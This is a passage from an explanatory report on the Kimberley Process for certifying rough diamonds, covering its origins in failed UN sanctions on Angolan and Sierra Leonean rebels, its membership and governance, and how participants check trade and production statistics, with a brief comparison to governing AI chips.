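# The Kimberley Process as a closed trading club, and whether AI chips could be governed the same way

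## What is the Kimberley Process, and in what sense is it a closed club?

The Kimberley Process (KP) is an international scheme under which governments certify rough diamonds, which are natural diamonds that have not yet been cut and polished. It began on 1 January 2003 and aims to stop rebel armies from funding wars by selling diamonds, something United Nations sanctions had failed to do in Angola and Sierra Leone. It is named after Kimberley, the South African mining town where southern African diamond-producing states met in May 2000 to discuss the problem.

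The members, which the scheme calls participants, are states and customs unions. Each one issues a certificate for every shipment of rough diamonds that leaves its territory and forbids its traders to trade rough diamonds with any country outside the scheme. That ban makes the KP a closed club, but only for trade. Membership is open "on a global, non-discriminatory basis" to any applicant willing and able to meet the requirements, under the core document that the Kimberley Process adopted in 2002. A country that stays out loses its lawful customers in member countries, and it loses more of them each time another country joins.

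### One parcel, from the gravel to the cutting works

Suppose a man digging beside a river in eastern Sierra Leone finds a few small diamonds. They are alluvial, meaning that water has carried them out of the rock that held them and scattered them through gravel over a wide area. People can dig for them with hand tools, and no company can fence off the whole deposit. The digger sells to a local buyer, who collects stones from many diggers and sells them to an exporter. The stones carry no reliable trace of where they were found or who sold them. Scientists do not yet agree on how to tell where a single diamond came from, according to the Kimberley Process' FAQ page, *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, so governments rely on paperwork from the mine onwards.

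At this stage the KP depends on the government of the producing country. Each participant undertakes to run "internal controls" that keep conflict diamonds out of its exports, and it designs those controls itself. An annex to the core document contains optional recommendations, such as that governments route cash purchases through official banks and tell one another where rebels may be mining. *The Key to Kimberley*, a study of seven participants by the Canadian non-governmental organisation IMPACT, described weak control over small-scale alluvial digging as one of the scheme's most serious problems. The same weakness had first exposed Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to conflict diamonds. An official who certifies a parcel relies on whatever the exporter can show about its early sales.

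The exporter takes the parcel to a government office. In Botswana, which publishes its procedure, an exporter shows the government a dealer's or cutter's licence and an invoice, and can get a signed certificate in one day. A KP certificate is a forgery-resistant document with a unique number. It names the exporter and importer and gives the weight in carats (a carat is a fifth of a gram), the value in US dollars, the number of parcels, and the dates of issue and expiry. It also gives the country of origin if all the stones come from one country. The parcel travels with the certificate in a tamper-resistant container. The certificate covers the whole shipment, so individual stones don't need their own numbers or records.

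If the container goes to Antwerp, the Belgian trading centre, it falls under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002). Rough diamonds may enter the European Union only in a container with unbroken seals and with a certificate validated by another participant's authority. Officials compare the contents with the certificate, opening either every container or those selected by a risk analysis. They also have specimens of other participants' certificates, stamps and signatures to check against. If everything matches, they confirm the import within ten working days. If it does not, they detain the shipment, but they may release it after corrections if the fault was unintentional. Under the core document, the importing authority also sends a confirmation of receipt to the office that issued the certificate, so officials in Sierra Leone can compare the weight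 that arrived with the weight they exported.

Dealers in Antwerp sort the stones and mix them with stones from other countries. An exporter sending the mixed parcel on to India needs a new certificate and must give conclusive evidence that the diamonds entered the EU lawfully. A signed declaration can be enough if the exporter belongs to an EU-approved trade organisation. The new certificate, called a mixed-origin certificate, need not name any country where the diamonds were mined. A 2024 decision allows it to name them, according to *How to define conflict diamonds?*, an article from the diamond company Rubel & Ménasché. Trading centres like Antwerp issue many of the export certificates. The Kimberley Process (2025) counted almost 35,000 for 2024, of which the United Arab Emirates, which mines no diamonds, issued more than 15,000.

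KP control ends once a diamond is polished. A stone that has only been sawn, split or ground to a rough outline still counts as rough, but a polished stone falls under a different customs code and can cross any border without a KP certificate. For this later stage, the industry has its own System of Warranties, which is separate from the government certificate. Sellers of rough and polished stones assure buyers on each invoice that the diamonds are conflict free, to the best of their knowledge or on their supplier's written guarantee.

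### The duties of a participant, and who is inside

A participant's main duties are to run internal controls, certify every export, refuse all trade in rough diamonds with non-participants, and share statistics with other participants. In practice, the ban exempts shipments in transit, which may pass through a participant's territory without a certificate check there if they leave unopened. The statistics cover production, imports and exports, so participants can see when a country exports far more than its mines could yield, or when two countries report different amounts for the trade between them.

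How much the ban hurts an outsider depends on which countries are members. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) reported that the KP had 60 participants in December 2026, representing 86 countries because the EU and its 27 member states count as one participant. Growth has been slow since the early years. In September 2013 there were already 55 participants, representing 81 countries. The Kimberley Process' *List of Participants* (2026) includes the main mining countries, among them Russia, Botswana, Angola and Canada, and the main trading centres. The United States and China are both on it.

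The ban's force depends most on India. Workers there cut and polish more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds, and in 2025 the country imported about 106 million carats of rough, worth around $11 billion, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). A mining country outside the club cannot lawfully sell to those workshops. It could try to cut its stones at home and export them polished, since the rules don't cover polished stones. The US Congress foresaw this in its *Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), which applies the Kimberley Process in the United States and required the President to report any evidence that people were cutting rough to avoid the scheme's rules. But an excluded country would struggle to quickly build a substitute for India's diamond sector, which directly employs over a million people.

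### What counts as a conflict diamond

Participants define conflict diamonds as rough diamonds "used by rebel movements or their allies to finance conflict ...". The definition refers to resolutions of the UN Security Council and General Assembly for the details.

The definition of a conflict diamond leaves out many abuses. If a government's own soldiers seize a diamond field, beat the diggers and sell what they find, those stones are not conflict diamonds. Stones from a criminal gang with no tie to a rebellion, or from a mine that uses forced labour, are not covered either. All of them can qualify for a certificate, and a jeweller who calls a diamond "conflict-free" in the KP's sense makes no claim about these abuses. Human Rights Watch (2016) credited the scheme with important progress against the trade it does cover, but thought that its narrow focus on anti-government rebels had damaged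 its credibility.

In the opening findings of the American statute, the US Congress named "rebels and state actors" as users of diamond money, but the scheme it adopted defines conflict diamonds in terms of rebels alone. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry in the KP, later proposed widening the definition to cover public security forces, private armed groups, forced labour and the worst forms of child labour, as the trade publication Rapaport reported. Participants have not adopted a wider definition, and a small number of them blocked agreement in 2025, according to *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (Parker, 2025).

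### Legal force without a treaty

The KP's core document is a set of recommendations for what each participant "should" do, not a treaty. The binding rules are in national law. Ministers and officials from 48 countries announced the scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland, on 5 November 2002, and nobody had to sign the documents.

In the United States, the Clean Diamond Trade Act requires the President to prohibit the import or export of any rough diamond that has not come through the Kimberley Process. Violators may face a civil penalty of up to $10,000. Wilful violators face a fine of up to $50,000 and, for individuals, up to ten years in prison. Customs officers can also seize the stones. The EU regulation applies in every member state, but each state sets its own penalties.

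A smuggler caught in New York or Antwerp can thus be tried in a national court, but the core document creates no tribunal for governments that issue certificates carelessly. It provides instead for dialogue and review among participants. The US President may suspend the American ban for a particular country, for up to a year at a time, if that country is taking effective steps to apply the scheme or if the suspension is in the US national interest. The Act as a whole has force only while a waiver from the World Trade Organization (WTO) or a suitable Security Council decision is in effect.

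Lawyers have disagreed about what to call such an arrangement. Feldman's *Conflict Diamonds, International Trade Regulation, and the Nature of Law* (2003) argued that the negotiators, who included campaigners and diamond dealers, had made law even though nobody had given them authority to legislate. Feldman relied on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's view that rules are law if they function as law, whatever body they come from. On that test, though, the KP's standing depends on how well it works, and Feldman was writing in its first year. It is easier to accept the narrower point that governments passed statutes even though they had signed nothing.

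### Who runs it

Participants meet in a plenary at least once a year and decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The plenary chooses the chair and vice-chair, and each year's vice-chair becomes chair the following year. India held the chair in 2026 and handed it to Ghana for 2027, and Armenia is due to follow in 2028.

Working groups and committees do most of the detailed work between plenaries. The Kimberley Process has working groups on monitoring, statistics, technical questions that diamond experts handle, and artisanal and alluvial production, which is small-scale digging like that in the Sierra Leone example. One committee deals with membership and the choice of vice-chair, and another with rules and procedures.

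The KP had no permanent staff for two decades, but since 2024 it has had a secretariat in Gaborone, Botswana. According to the Kimberley Process' *KP Secretariat*, the secretariat does strictly administrative work (keeping records, hosting data and supporting the chair) and has no part in policy. Its first executive secretary, Bojun Tang, is a former Chinese trade official who previously headed China's delegation to the KP.

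The main observers at KP meetings are the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, and the Civil Society Coalition, which brings together non-governmental organisations. People often call the KP a tripartite arrangement for this reason, according to the KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2013). The guide also listed two smaller observers, the Diamond Development Initiative and the African Diamond Producers Association. Observers can argue their views and help with inspections, but only participants can make decisions.

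### How Taiwan trades without a seat

Taiwan is the only place that is neither fully inside the scheme nor fully outside it. The Taipei Times (2007) reported that Taiwan had complied with the scheme's guidelines since 2003, but that China opposed its admission as a participant. For some years, Taiwanese representatives attended plenaries as members of the World Diamond Council instead.

The KP accommodates Taiwan in a footnote to its numbered list of participants, where it notes that "the rough diamond-trading entity of Chinese Taipei" has also met the minimum requirements. The American statute allows the Secretary of State to recognise a "customs territory" as a participant, and the Council of the European Union amended its definition to include any WTO member or separate customs territory that fulfils the requirements. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory, so officials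 can accept its certificates without taking a position on whether it is a state.

The volume is tiny, with 24 import certificates and 7 export certificates in 2024. The arrangement still matters for the design of a trading club because Taiwan's controls give it access to the market without a vote on the rules, whereas membership normally brings both.

### Chips and compute

An AI chip is a specialised processor that developers use in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models. Compute is the processing power these chips supply, which a company can own or rent from a data centre. Advanced chips are valuable physical goods that few firms can make, and many cross a border before anyone uses them. Governments that want a say in who can build powerful AI might therefore certify one another's controls and trade chips only among themselves, as KP participants do with rough diamonds. Rented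 compute complicates the comparison, because a customer can use a chip in another country without the chip crossing a border.

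## Why did certificates replace UN sanctions on named rebels?

Before the Kimberley Process, the United Nations Security Council tried to stop rebel diamond sales one country at a time. It banned imports of diamonds from Angola in 1998 and from Sierra Leone in 2000, except stones that the country's government had certified. Smugglers got round both bans by taking stones to a neighbouring country and selling them as local. That experience led governments, diamond companies and campaigners to negotiate a rule that every rough diamond traded internationally needs a certificate, wherever it comes from.

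### Diamonds and the two wars

Angola's civil war began in 1975, when Portugal gave up its colony. During the Cold War, the United States backed the rebel National Union for the Total Independence of Angola (UNITA), led by Jonas Savimbi. When foreign support dwindled, both sides needed other money. The government had oil, and UNITA held diamond fields. UNITA lost an election in 1992, rejected the result and went back to war.

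In December 1998 the British campaign group Global Witness published *A Rough Trade*, which investigated how UNITA paid for this. It estimated that UNITA had controlled 60 to 70 per cent of Angola's diamond production since 1992 and had earned at least $3.72 billion from it. Estimated yearly earnings peaked at $700 million in 1996 and 1997 and fell to $200 million in 1998, though Global Witness accepted that nobody could record such sales precisely.

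Estimates for later years are lower still. De Beers, the company that bought most of the world's rough diamonds, valued Angola's conflict diamonds at $150 million for 1999. According to a news agency story in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, a UN panel found in 2001 that smugglers took more than $350 million worth of diamonds out of Angola each year and that UNITA did a quarter to a third of the smuggling. UNITA's share would be roughly $90 million to $120 million. Government troops had captured UNITA's headquarters at Andulo in October 1999, so sanctions alone can't explain the fall.

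The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) started the war in Sierra Leone in 1991, and later in the decade it made the diamond fields of Kono and Tongo its main military target. At first its fighters dug for themselves or forced others to dig. Later they let diggers keep one pile of gravel and set aside another for the RUF, although guards took any large stone from either pile. A UN panel on Sierra Leone, whose report was published as *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2000), estimated that the RUF's diamonds were worth $25 million to $125 million a year. The RUF's lack of heavy machinery suggested a low figure, but it had supported 3,500 to 5,000 fighters for several years, which suggested a high one. The panel thought even the lowest estimate was more than enough to keep the RUF fighting, since the group relied almost entirely on light weapons.

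These sums were small for the diamond trade. De Beers estimated that conflict diamonds from Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo came to $255 million in 1999, less than 4 per cent of world production. Some researchers thought the true Congolese figure was double the De Beers estimate. People were already smuggling far more diamonds past customs officers to avoid tax or launder money, and one consultant put this illicit trade at 20 per cent of all rough diamonds. Dealers told the Sierra Leone panel that rebel stones reached the market in the same way, often through the same people.

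### A ban on diamonds from Angola

The UN Security Council banned the sale of arms and fuel to UNITA in 1993 and restricted foreign travel by UNITA officials in 1997. In June 1998, resolution 1173 required every state to prohibit the direct or indirect import of Angolan diamonds that lacked a certificate of origin from the Angolan government. States also had to freeze UNITA's funds and, once the Council's sanctions committee had issued guidelines, stop sales of mining equipment to areas outside government control.

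The sanctions already relied on certificates, but only for stones that an importer declared as Angolan. A dealer who declared the same stones as Zambian did not need one. Global Witness pointed out this loophole within six months and recommended that the Council require a certificate of origin for all diamonds in trade, with checks by independent experts. This was the central idea of the Kimberley Process, more than a year before the first meeting at Kimberley.

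Global Witness also argued that diamond experts could easily tell where a stone came from, often down to the mine. If customs officers could have done this routinely, Belgium could have enforced the Angolan ban by inspecting the stones. But UN investigators later found that experts sometimes struggled to tell where a parcel came from, particularly when a dealer had mixed stones from several areas.

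### What the Fowler panel found

In May 1999 the UN Security Council set up a panel to find out who was breaking the UNITA sanctions and how. Anders Möllander, a Swedish ambassador, chaired the panel, and its ten members included officials from Botswana, South Africa, the United States, Russia and China. The *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000) is usually called the Fowler Report, after Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who led the Council's sanctions committee for Angola.

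Panel members visited nearly 30 countries. In January 2000 Fowler and two panel members went to Angola and interviewed UNITA defectors on videotape, with no Angolan officials in the room. The panel used only information that more than one trusted source had confirmed. It required direct evidence and confirmation from at least two other sources before it named a political leader.

It still named two sitting presidents, Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, and Mobutu Sese Seko, the former president of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Mobutu and then Eyadéma had given UNITA end-user certificates, in which a state declares that it is the final buyer of a shipment of weapons. Arms brokers used the certificates to buy weapons for UNITA, most of them from Bulgaria after 1997. UNITA's former representative in Togo told the panel that Togo normally kept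 a fifth of each shipment, or took its value in cash.

UNITA often paid for weapons directly in diamonds. It put together parcels worth $4 million to $5 million, and its experts agreed on a value with the broker's experts. When it needed cash, couriers took stones to a friendly country to meet buyers. Savimbi would telephone Compaoré to announce a delegation, and someone from the president's office would meet the courier in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, and provide an escort. The panel concluded that authorities at the highest level in Burkina Faso and Rwanda had protected deals between UNITA and Antwerp dealers.

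Antwerp handled nearly 80 per cent of the world's trade in rough diamonds. About 3,500 traders there had registered with the industry's Diamond High Council, but registration was voluntary, and another 4,000 to 5,000 dealers, jewellers, manufacturers and brokers worked outside the system. Belgium had set up a diamond task force in 1999 that had never met. The panel thought the lax regulation came largely from a fear that traders would take their business elsewhere. It criticised London more mildly, for recording the last country a parcel had passed through instead of the country where the stones were mined. The panel also had information that a dealer in Johannesburg mixed UNITA's stones with the output of small licensed mines and half-polished them to hide their origin.

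Angola's own certificates also failed to keep rebel diamonds out of legal trade. Almost anyone in the country could legally own and sell diamonds. Five licensed companies bought stones through agents all over Angola, most of whom earned a commission and so had little reason to ask where a stone came from. The panel had no doubt that some diamonds from UNITA areas left the capital, Luanda, with genuine government papers.

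Six of the panel's 39 recommendations dealt with diamonds. The panel wanted states to confiscate rough diamonds if the holder could not establish their legal origin, and to make dealing in undeclared rough diamonds a crime. It said dealers who broke the sanctions should lose their registration and be barred from the industry worldwide. It wanted any tighter controls in Antwerp to be accompanied by checks in India, Israel, Britain and the United States, so that traders could not escape them by moving. It also called for a conference of experts to design controls covering diamonds from the mine to the diamond exchanges.

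Bulgaria's envoy called the accusations against his country "absolutely unfounded", RFE/RL reported. Burkina Faso's representative complained to the UN Security Council that he had seen the report only the evening before (*Security Council 4113th meeting (Resumption 1)*, 2000). The panel had proposed penalties for governments that deliberately broke the sanctions, including a three-year arms embargo. In April 2000 the Council asked for a team of five experts to continue the investigation for six months and promised to consider further measures (United Nations, *Security Council Votes to Tighten Sanctions Against UNITA*, 2000).

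### Sierra Leone's stones and its neighbours' labels

The UN Security Council repeated the Angolan approach in Sierra Leone. On 5 July 2000 it adopted resolution 1306, which banned imports of all rough diamonds from Sierra Leone for an initial 18 months. Fourteen members voted in favour and Mali abstained (United Nations, 2000). Diamonds that the government certified would become exempt once the Council's sanctions committee reported that an effective certificate system was operating.

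Sierra Leone had a new system by October. Belgium's Diamond High Council gave technical help, and Britain and the United States gave money. The government printed numbered certificates on security paper, recorded exports in a database, and sent digital photographs of each package to the importing country, which confirmed its arrival electronically. The KP later adopted several of these features.

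The certificate was hard to forge, but it had little effect on the RUF, which did not use official channels. Sierra Leone had officially exported only 9,320 carats in 1999. The Sierra Leone panel found that most RUF diamonds went through Liberia with the involvement of senior Liberian officials. No UN ban covered Liberian diamonds in 2000. The panel thought the embargo had done harm at first. Official exports had risen to 26,300 carats in the first half of 2000 as dealers tried to trade legally, and the embargo pushed them back to their old smuggling routes.

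The panel then compared what Sierra Leone's neighbours could produce or had officially exported with what Belgium recorded as coming from them.

| Country | Production or official exports, in carats | Belgian imports under that country's name, in carats |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 1999 | 8,500 exported | 1.75 million |
| The Gambia, 1999 | No diamond mines | 206,000 |
| Guinea, 1999 | 357,000 exported | 554,000 |
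| Côte d'Ivoire, mid to late 1990s | About 75,000 exported a year | About 1 million a year |

Many of the "Liberian" stones had never been in Liberia. The panel checked the addresses on invoices in Monrovia, the Liberian capital, and found that most of the companies did not exist. Dealers were using Liberia's name to hide the origin of stones from other countries, including some stones that had nothing to do with any war. This larger fraud helped hide Liberia's real trade in RUF diamonds.

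### From one source to every stone

A customs officer in Antwerp could enforce the ban on Sierra Leone only by showing that a stone came from Sierra Leone. The dealer had reason to name another country, and the paperwork was often unreliable. In South Africa, the Sierra Leone panel saw a Zambian export certificate that anyone with a laptop and a rubber stamp could have made in five minutes.

Banning diamonds from each neighbour in turn would have left smugglers a way around the bans, since a smuggler who can no longer call a stone Liberian can call it Ghanaian. Each new embargo also hurts honest miners in the country it covers. The panel nonetheless recommended that the Council embargo diamonds from Liberia and the Gambia, and from Guinea and Côte d'Ivoire too if they failed to adopt certificates within six months.

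Requiring certificates for all rough diamonds puts the burden of proof on the seller. Customs officers no longer have to connect a parcel with rebels, because no parcel can enter without a certificate from a recognised government. Anyone who wants to sell a stone as Gambian needs a certificate from the Gambian government, which must explain how a country without mines came to have diamonds. The Fowler panel had similarly proposed confiscating stones whose holders could not establish their legal origin.

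The universal rule works only if all the large markets apply it and governments refuse to certify smuggled stones. If one large market does not apply it, uncertified stones will flow there. The Fowler panel's own evidence gave reason to doubt that governments would refuse. Zaire and Togo had issued false end-user certificates for weapons in return for diamonds and cash, and Angola had certified UNITA's stones without checking where they came from. The Sierra Leone panel expected a global scheme to make false declarations harder but not to stop smuggling completely.

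Sanctions were still necessary under the new rule. When Liberia asked to join in 2003, the Kimberley Process refused to consider an application until the Security Council lifted its embargo on Liberian diamonds.

### From Kimberley to Interlaken

South Africa hosted the Kimberley meeting in May 2000, two months after the Fowler Report, and a South African, Abbey Chikane, later chaired the scheme in its first year. The peaceful producers of southern Africa, such as Botswana and Namibia, had good reason to help write the rules. They depended heavily on diamonds, and producers in the region had worried that an international solution to Angola's problem would "drag down an entire global industry", a concern the Fowler panel shared.

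Campaigners had given them that reason. Partnership Africa Canada (now IMPACT) published *The Heart of the Matter*, its report on Sierra Leone, in 2000. Throughout the talks, it and Global Witness pressed for certificates and independent checks. Ian Smillie, who wrote for Partnership Africa Canada, was also the diamond expert on the UN's Sierra Leone panel, so the panel's call for a global certificate wasn't independent of the campaign, although the panel's trade figures came from governments.

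De Beers had been a target of the campaign. According to a 1994 Human Rights Watch report cited by Global Witness, the company had admitted spending $500 million in 1992 on Angolan diamonds, both legally and illegally mined. De Beers bought stones on the open market to keep prices stable. In 1999 it stopped buying Angolan diamonds, except from one mine whose output it had contracted to buy. The Fowler panel heard much anecdotal evidence that this made UNITA's stones harder to sell and lowered their price. A universal certificate would put similar limits on competitors still willing to buy.

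At the beginning of 1999 the rest of the industry denied that there was a problem, according to the Sierra Leone panel, but by the end of 2000 the most specific proposals were coming from industry, including a detailed World Diamond Council plan for export and import controls.

By then, governments had held four meetings in the Kimberley series and another in London. On 1 December 2000 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 55/56, which called for careful and urgent work on a "simple and workable international certification scheme for rough diamonds". The scheme was to have agreed minimum standards and the widest possible participation. The Sierra Leone panel welcomed this but noted that some governments and companies wanted a minimal scheme and a long period of study.

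The United States had influence because it was the largest market for diamond jewellery. It had helped to pay for Sierra Leone's certificates, and in 2000 Congress was already considering its own law on conflict diamonds.

Namibia offered to host a workshop on technical questions early in 2001. At a meeting in Ottawa in March 2002, governments agreed to publish trade figures every quarter and production figures every six months, but they did not agree on how to collect them. When ministers and officials announced the scheme at Interlaken that November, it had no regular system of independent inspection. Partnership Africa Canada complained that companies and countries that had traded in conflict diamonds could go on regulating themselves.

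### Why countries without rebels joined

Almost all the countries that joined had no rebels selling diamonds. One reason to join was the fear that customers would turn against all diamonds, as many had turned against fur. In 1998 the world's miners produced rough diamonds worth $6.7 billion, and jewellers sold the finished jewellery for close to $50 billion, according to IMPACT. Much of that value depended on the diamond's image, and shoppers could not tell a Botswanan stone from an Angolan one.

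The share of British adults who knew about conflict diamonds rose from 9 per cent in May 2000 to 25 per cent in January 2003, and American polls showed a rise from 7 per cent in October 2000 to 26 per cent in July 2003, according to *New Kimberley Membership List Announced* (2003) in Partnership Africa Canada's newsletter, Other Facets. Yet *Blood on our fingers (Part 2)* in The Irish Times reported that American sales of diamond jewellery grew by 12 per cent in a single year during the campaign, to $25 billion. The campaigners in that article were telling shoppers to question their jewellers. No large boycott had taken place, so the industry was responding to the threat of one.

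A second reason was the ban on trade with outsiders. Belgium, India, Israel, Britain and the United States would all refuse uncertified stones, even from countries that had never had a rebellion. In a 2003 interview quoted by the Maltese newspaper Business Today (2003), Chikane said countries left off the list would be unable to trade rough diamonds with those on it. Consumer opinion can explain why the large markets and producers built the scheme, but the prospect of losing buyers better explains why countries with little public debate about diamonds passed laws and printed certificates.

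### The first list of members

When the scheme began, many members were not prepared for it. Governments were supposed to send each other sample certificates, but many received fewer than a dozen. Some countries lacked the laws and facilities to run the scheme, as the president of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses said in JCK's *WFDB Welcomes New Deadline for Kimberley Process Implementation*.

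At a plenary in Johannesburg in April, participants agreed on a final extension and created a Participation Committee to examine each candidate's documents. Its members were Angola, Canada, the European Community, Israel, Russia, South Africa and the United States, with one seat each for non-governmental organisations and the World Diamond Council. Other Facets reports that the committee asked for copies of laws and certificates, and sent further questions to governments whose rules did not mention internal controls or penalties.

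Rapaport News' *New List of Kimberley Process Member Countries* (2003) reported that Chikane published a list of 40 participants on 31 July 2003. Of the 63 candidates, 23 had failed, the same number given in IDEX Online's *23 Countries Did Not Make The KPCS List* (2003). Other Facets counted 24, apparently because its own list left out Lebanon. Malta was among the countries that missed the deadline. Members had until 31 August to stop all shipments to and from the excluded countries. An excluded country could send in its documents later and join as soon as the committee approved them.

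The committee had checked only paperwork. Global Witness' *Kimberley Process finally agrees membership list* warned that the 40 countries met the requirements "on paper" but that nobody could tell without regular monitoring whether they were stopping the trade. Partnership Africa Canada wanted urgent inspections of two countries that had passed, the Republic of Congo and Zimbabwe.

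## How do participants check one another?

The Kimberley Process began in January 2003 without an agreed way to check whether members followed its rules. Campaigners wanted compulsory inspections. At a plenary in South Africa later that year, participants settled for a "voluntary peer review", as JCK's *Kimberley Process Agrees to Peer Review* called it. Governments would inspect one another by invitation, on the theory that a country under suspicion would want to clear its name. Alex Yearsley of Global Witness said it was "not everything we wanted" but a step in the right direction.

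Each government writes an annual report, supplies statistics and is expected to invite an inspection team at least once every five years. Participants revised this system in 2006 and 2019, but inspections still depend on the host's consent.

### Annual reports

By 31 March each year, participants report on the laws, offices and procedures they used to apply the scheme in the previous year. The Working Group on Monitoring, which includes governments, the diamond industry and campaigners, reads the reports alongside the trade statistics. It follows up anything odd and summarises its findings for the plenary, according to Benson's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, written for the World Diamond Council.

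These reports can show that a country has no penalty for smuggling or has nobody in charge of checking exports. But each government writes its own report, and officials who let smuggled stones through are unlikely to mention it. Some governments don't submit a report at all. IANS reported that by the plenary of December 2026, eight months after the deadline, the 60 participants had submitted 54 reports for 2025.

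### Matching exports with imports

Participants' trade figures cover the weight in carats, the value in dollars and the number of certificates. Statisticians can compare two countries' records of the same trade, a method economists call mirror comparison.

In an example from the KP Civil Society Coalition, country A reports shipping 100,000 carats worth $10 million to country B, so B should report importing the same quantity and value from A. If B reports 130,000 carats instead, someone may have brought in 30,000 carats on forged certificates, or A's officials may have left some shipments out of their records. If B reports only 70,000 carats, some parcels may have disappeared on the way. The figures can also differ for innocent reasons. For example, a parcel that leaves A in December and reaches B in January is counted in different years.

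The KP's public tables give each participant's total trade, not its trade with each partner, so outsiders can compare world totals but cannot repeat this test for a particular pair of countries. The Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* (2026) put exports for 2025 at 264.1 million carats and imports at 263.6 million, a difference of about 0.2 per cent. Exporting countries counted 30,583 certificates and importing countries 30,469. The totals matched less closely in 2024, when reported imports exceeded exports by 2.5 million carats even though importers counted 470 fewer certificates than exporters. A close match in world totals is weak evidence that the records are accurate, because one country's overcount can cancel another's undercount.

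### Matching exports with mines

Participants can also use the statistics to compare a country's exports with its production. A country that imports no rough diamonds cannot go on exporting more than it mines. The Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo in 2004 over a discrepancy of this kind. The table below makes the comparison for four countries that reported no imports in 2024, using the Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* for that year.

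| Country | Production in 2024, in carats | Exports in 2024, in carats |
|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | 695,888.15 | 1,244,193.48 |
| Zimbabwe | 5,293,329.41 | 7,772,214.71 |
| Sierra Leone | 573,982.91 | 573,982.91 |
| Tanzania | 373,678.91 | 373,678.91 |

Lesotho exported 79 per cent more than it mined, and Zimbabwe 47 per cent more. Neither figure proves smuggling, because mining companies often hold stones back when prices are low and sell them later, but a monitor should ask to see the stock records. Lesotho's production figure is also identical, down to the hundredth of a carat, to the one in the Kimberley Process' *Global Summary* of production for 2025. The country's mines are very unlikely to have produced exactly the same weight two years running, so one figure is probably a copy of the other.

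The perfect matches for Sierra Leone and Tanzania are also suspicious. Miners and dealers normally hold some stones at the end of a year, so production and exports should differ a little. Sierra Leone's figures for 2025 suggest that someone may have calculated production by adding up exports. Its production that year exceeded its exports by 23.53 carats, exactly the amount that the Kimberley Process' *Global Summary* shows it exported in the third quarter. Counting that quarter in both halves of the year would produce this difference.

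Where thousands of people dig by hand, an official may first weigh a stone when an exporter brings it in, so a government may understandably count exports as production. But then comparing the two figures is useless as a test, because exports can never exceed production, however many stones come in over the border. A monitor would need a separate estimate of how much the diggings can yield.

Large industrial mines keep better records, but mistakes get through there too. A KP table dated 29 May 2025 put Botswana's 2024 production at 28.2 million carats, worth $3.3 billion. The Kimberley Process' *Botswana* page now gives 18.1 million carats and $1.4 billion. The difference of 10.1 million carats was about a twelfth of the world's reported production. It looks like a clerical error that an outside source could have exposed before publication. In April 2025, the Bank of Botswana had reported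 that Debswana, the country's main diamond company, mined 17.9 million carats in 2024, according to The Gazette's *Diamond Gloom Deepens as Debswana Output Drops 31%*.

The corrected value is also odd, because it implies a price of $75 a carat, compared with $131 in 2023 and $128 in 2025. Malunga relied on this figure in *Botswana Loses Diamond Crown to Angola* to report that Angola had become Africa's largest producer by value.

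Official sources disagree about Guyana as well. The KP recorded diamond exports of $6.7 million for 2024, while the central bank's annual report gave $12 million (Kaieteur News, 2025). Both cases support the recommendation in Global Witness' *Loopholes in the Kimberley Process* (2007) to check the data regularly against outside sources, such as UN trade statistics, and to have it analysed independently.

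### Frauds that leave matching records

Smugglers can still take uncertified stones to a neighbouring country and sell them as local, as they did under the UN embargoes. The neighbour then issues a genuine certificate, and the importing country records the same weight and value, so the two countries' trade records match. The fraud can be detected only if the neighbour exports more diamonds than its own fields could plausibly produce.

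The KP has acknowledged smuggling of this kind. It suspended the Central African Republic in May 2013, after rebels seized power. A year later, the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic* (2014) noted that mining was continuing and that some international shipments had contained the country's diamonds. JCK reported that Antwerp's diamond trade body had announced the seizure of one such parcel, which had come from Dubai. Inspectors found those stones by examining the parcel, not by comparing national totals.

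Records can also match when the valuation is false. Mmegi, a newspaper in Botswana, described a trader who declares a $100 million shipment at $50 million, pays less export tax and shares the gain with a corrupt official. The trader sends the stones to a related company in a secrecy jurisdiction, and that company sells them at the real price. Both governments record $50 million for the first shipment, so the mirror comparison shows no discrepancy.

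A sign of the fraud may appear when the stones leave the second country. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which mines no diamonds, imported rough diamonds at an average of $78 a carat and exported them at $104. It exported 1.5 million fewer carats than it imported, but declared the exports to be worth $2.1 billion more than the imports. The gap was similar in 2024, when the average import and export prices were $88 and $115, according to the Kimberley Process' *United Arab Emirates* page. In the European Union, whose trade centres on Antwerp, the average price fell from $112 a carat on import to $107 on export in 2025.

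Dealers add some value honestly by sorting mixed parcels into matched groups that cutters want. They may also keep the cheaper stones for later. Antwerp's dealers sort stones too, but the two centres buy from different mines, so averages can't show how much of the Emirati gap is fraud. Partnership Africa Canada compared Zimbabwe's declared exports with Emirati trade figures and estimated that undervaluation had cost Zimbabwe about $770 million between 2008 and 2012, according to NewsDay's *Zimbabwe loses $770 million diamond money* (2014). Any value that dealers added by honest sorting would make the true loss smaller.

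Ahmed Bin Sulayem, who runs Dubai's commodities centre, said that the Emirati KP office valued only exports and had no mandate to examine the value of imports, according to *Dubai Probing Rough Diamond Values*. Yet Even-Zohar (2005), in *Under-valued Rough Diamond Imports into Dubai Trigger Filing of Suspicious Activities Reports*, found that Dubai's KP authority had once sent some parcels back to Africa because the declared values were far too low. Importing authorities can therefore challenge a price if they choose to.

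The dispute damaged the KP in 2016, when the Civil Society Coalition boycotted the scheme for the UAE's year as chair. The National reported that the coalition's complaints included undervaluation. Bin Sulayem, the chair, planned studies and workshops on how to value rough diamonds but did not expect countries to agree on a method before his term ended.

### Once dealers mix the stones

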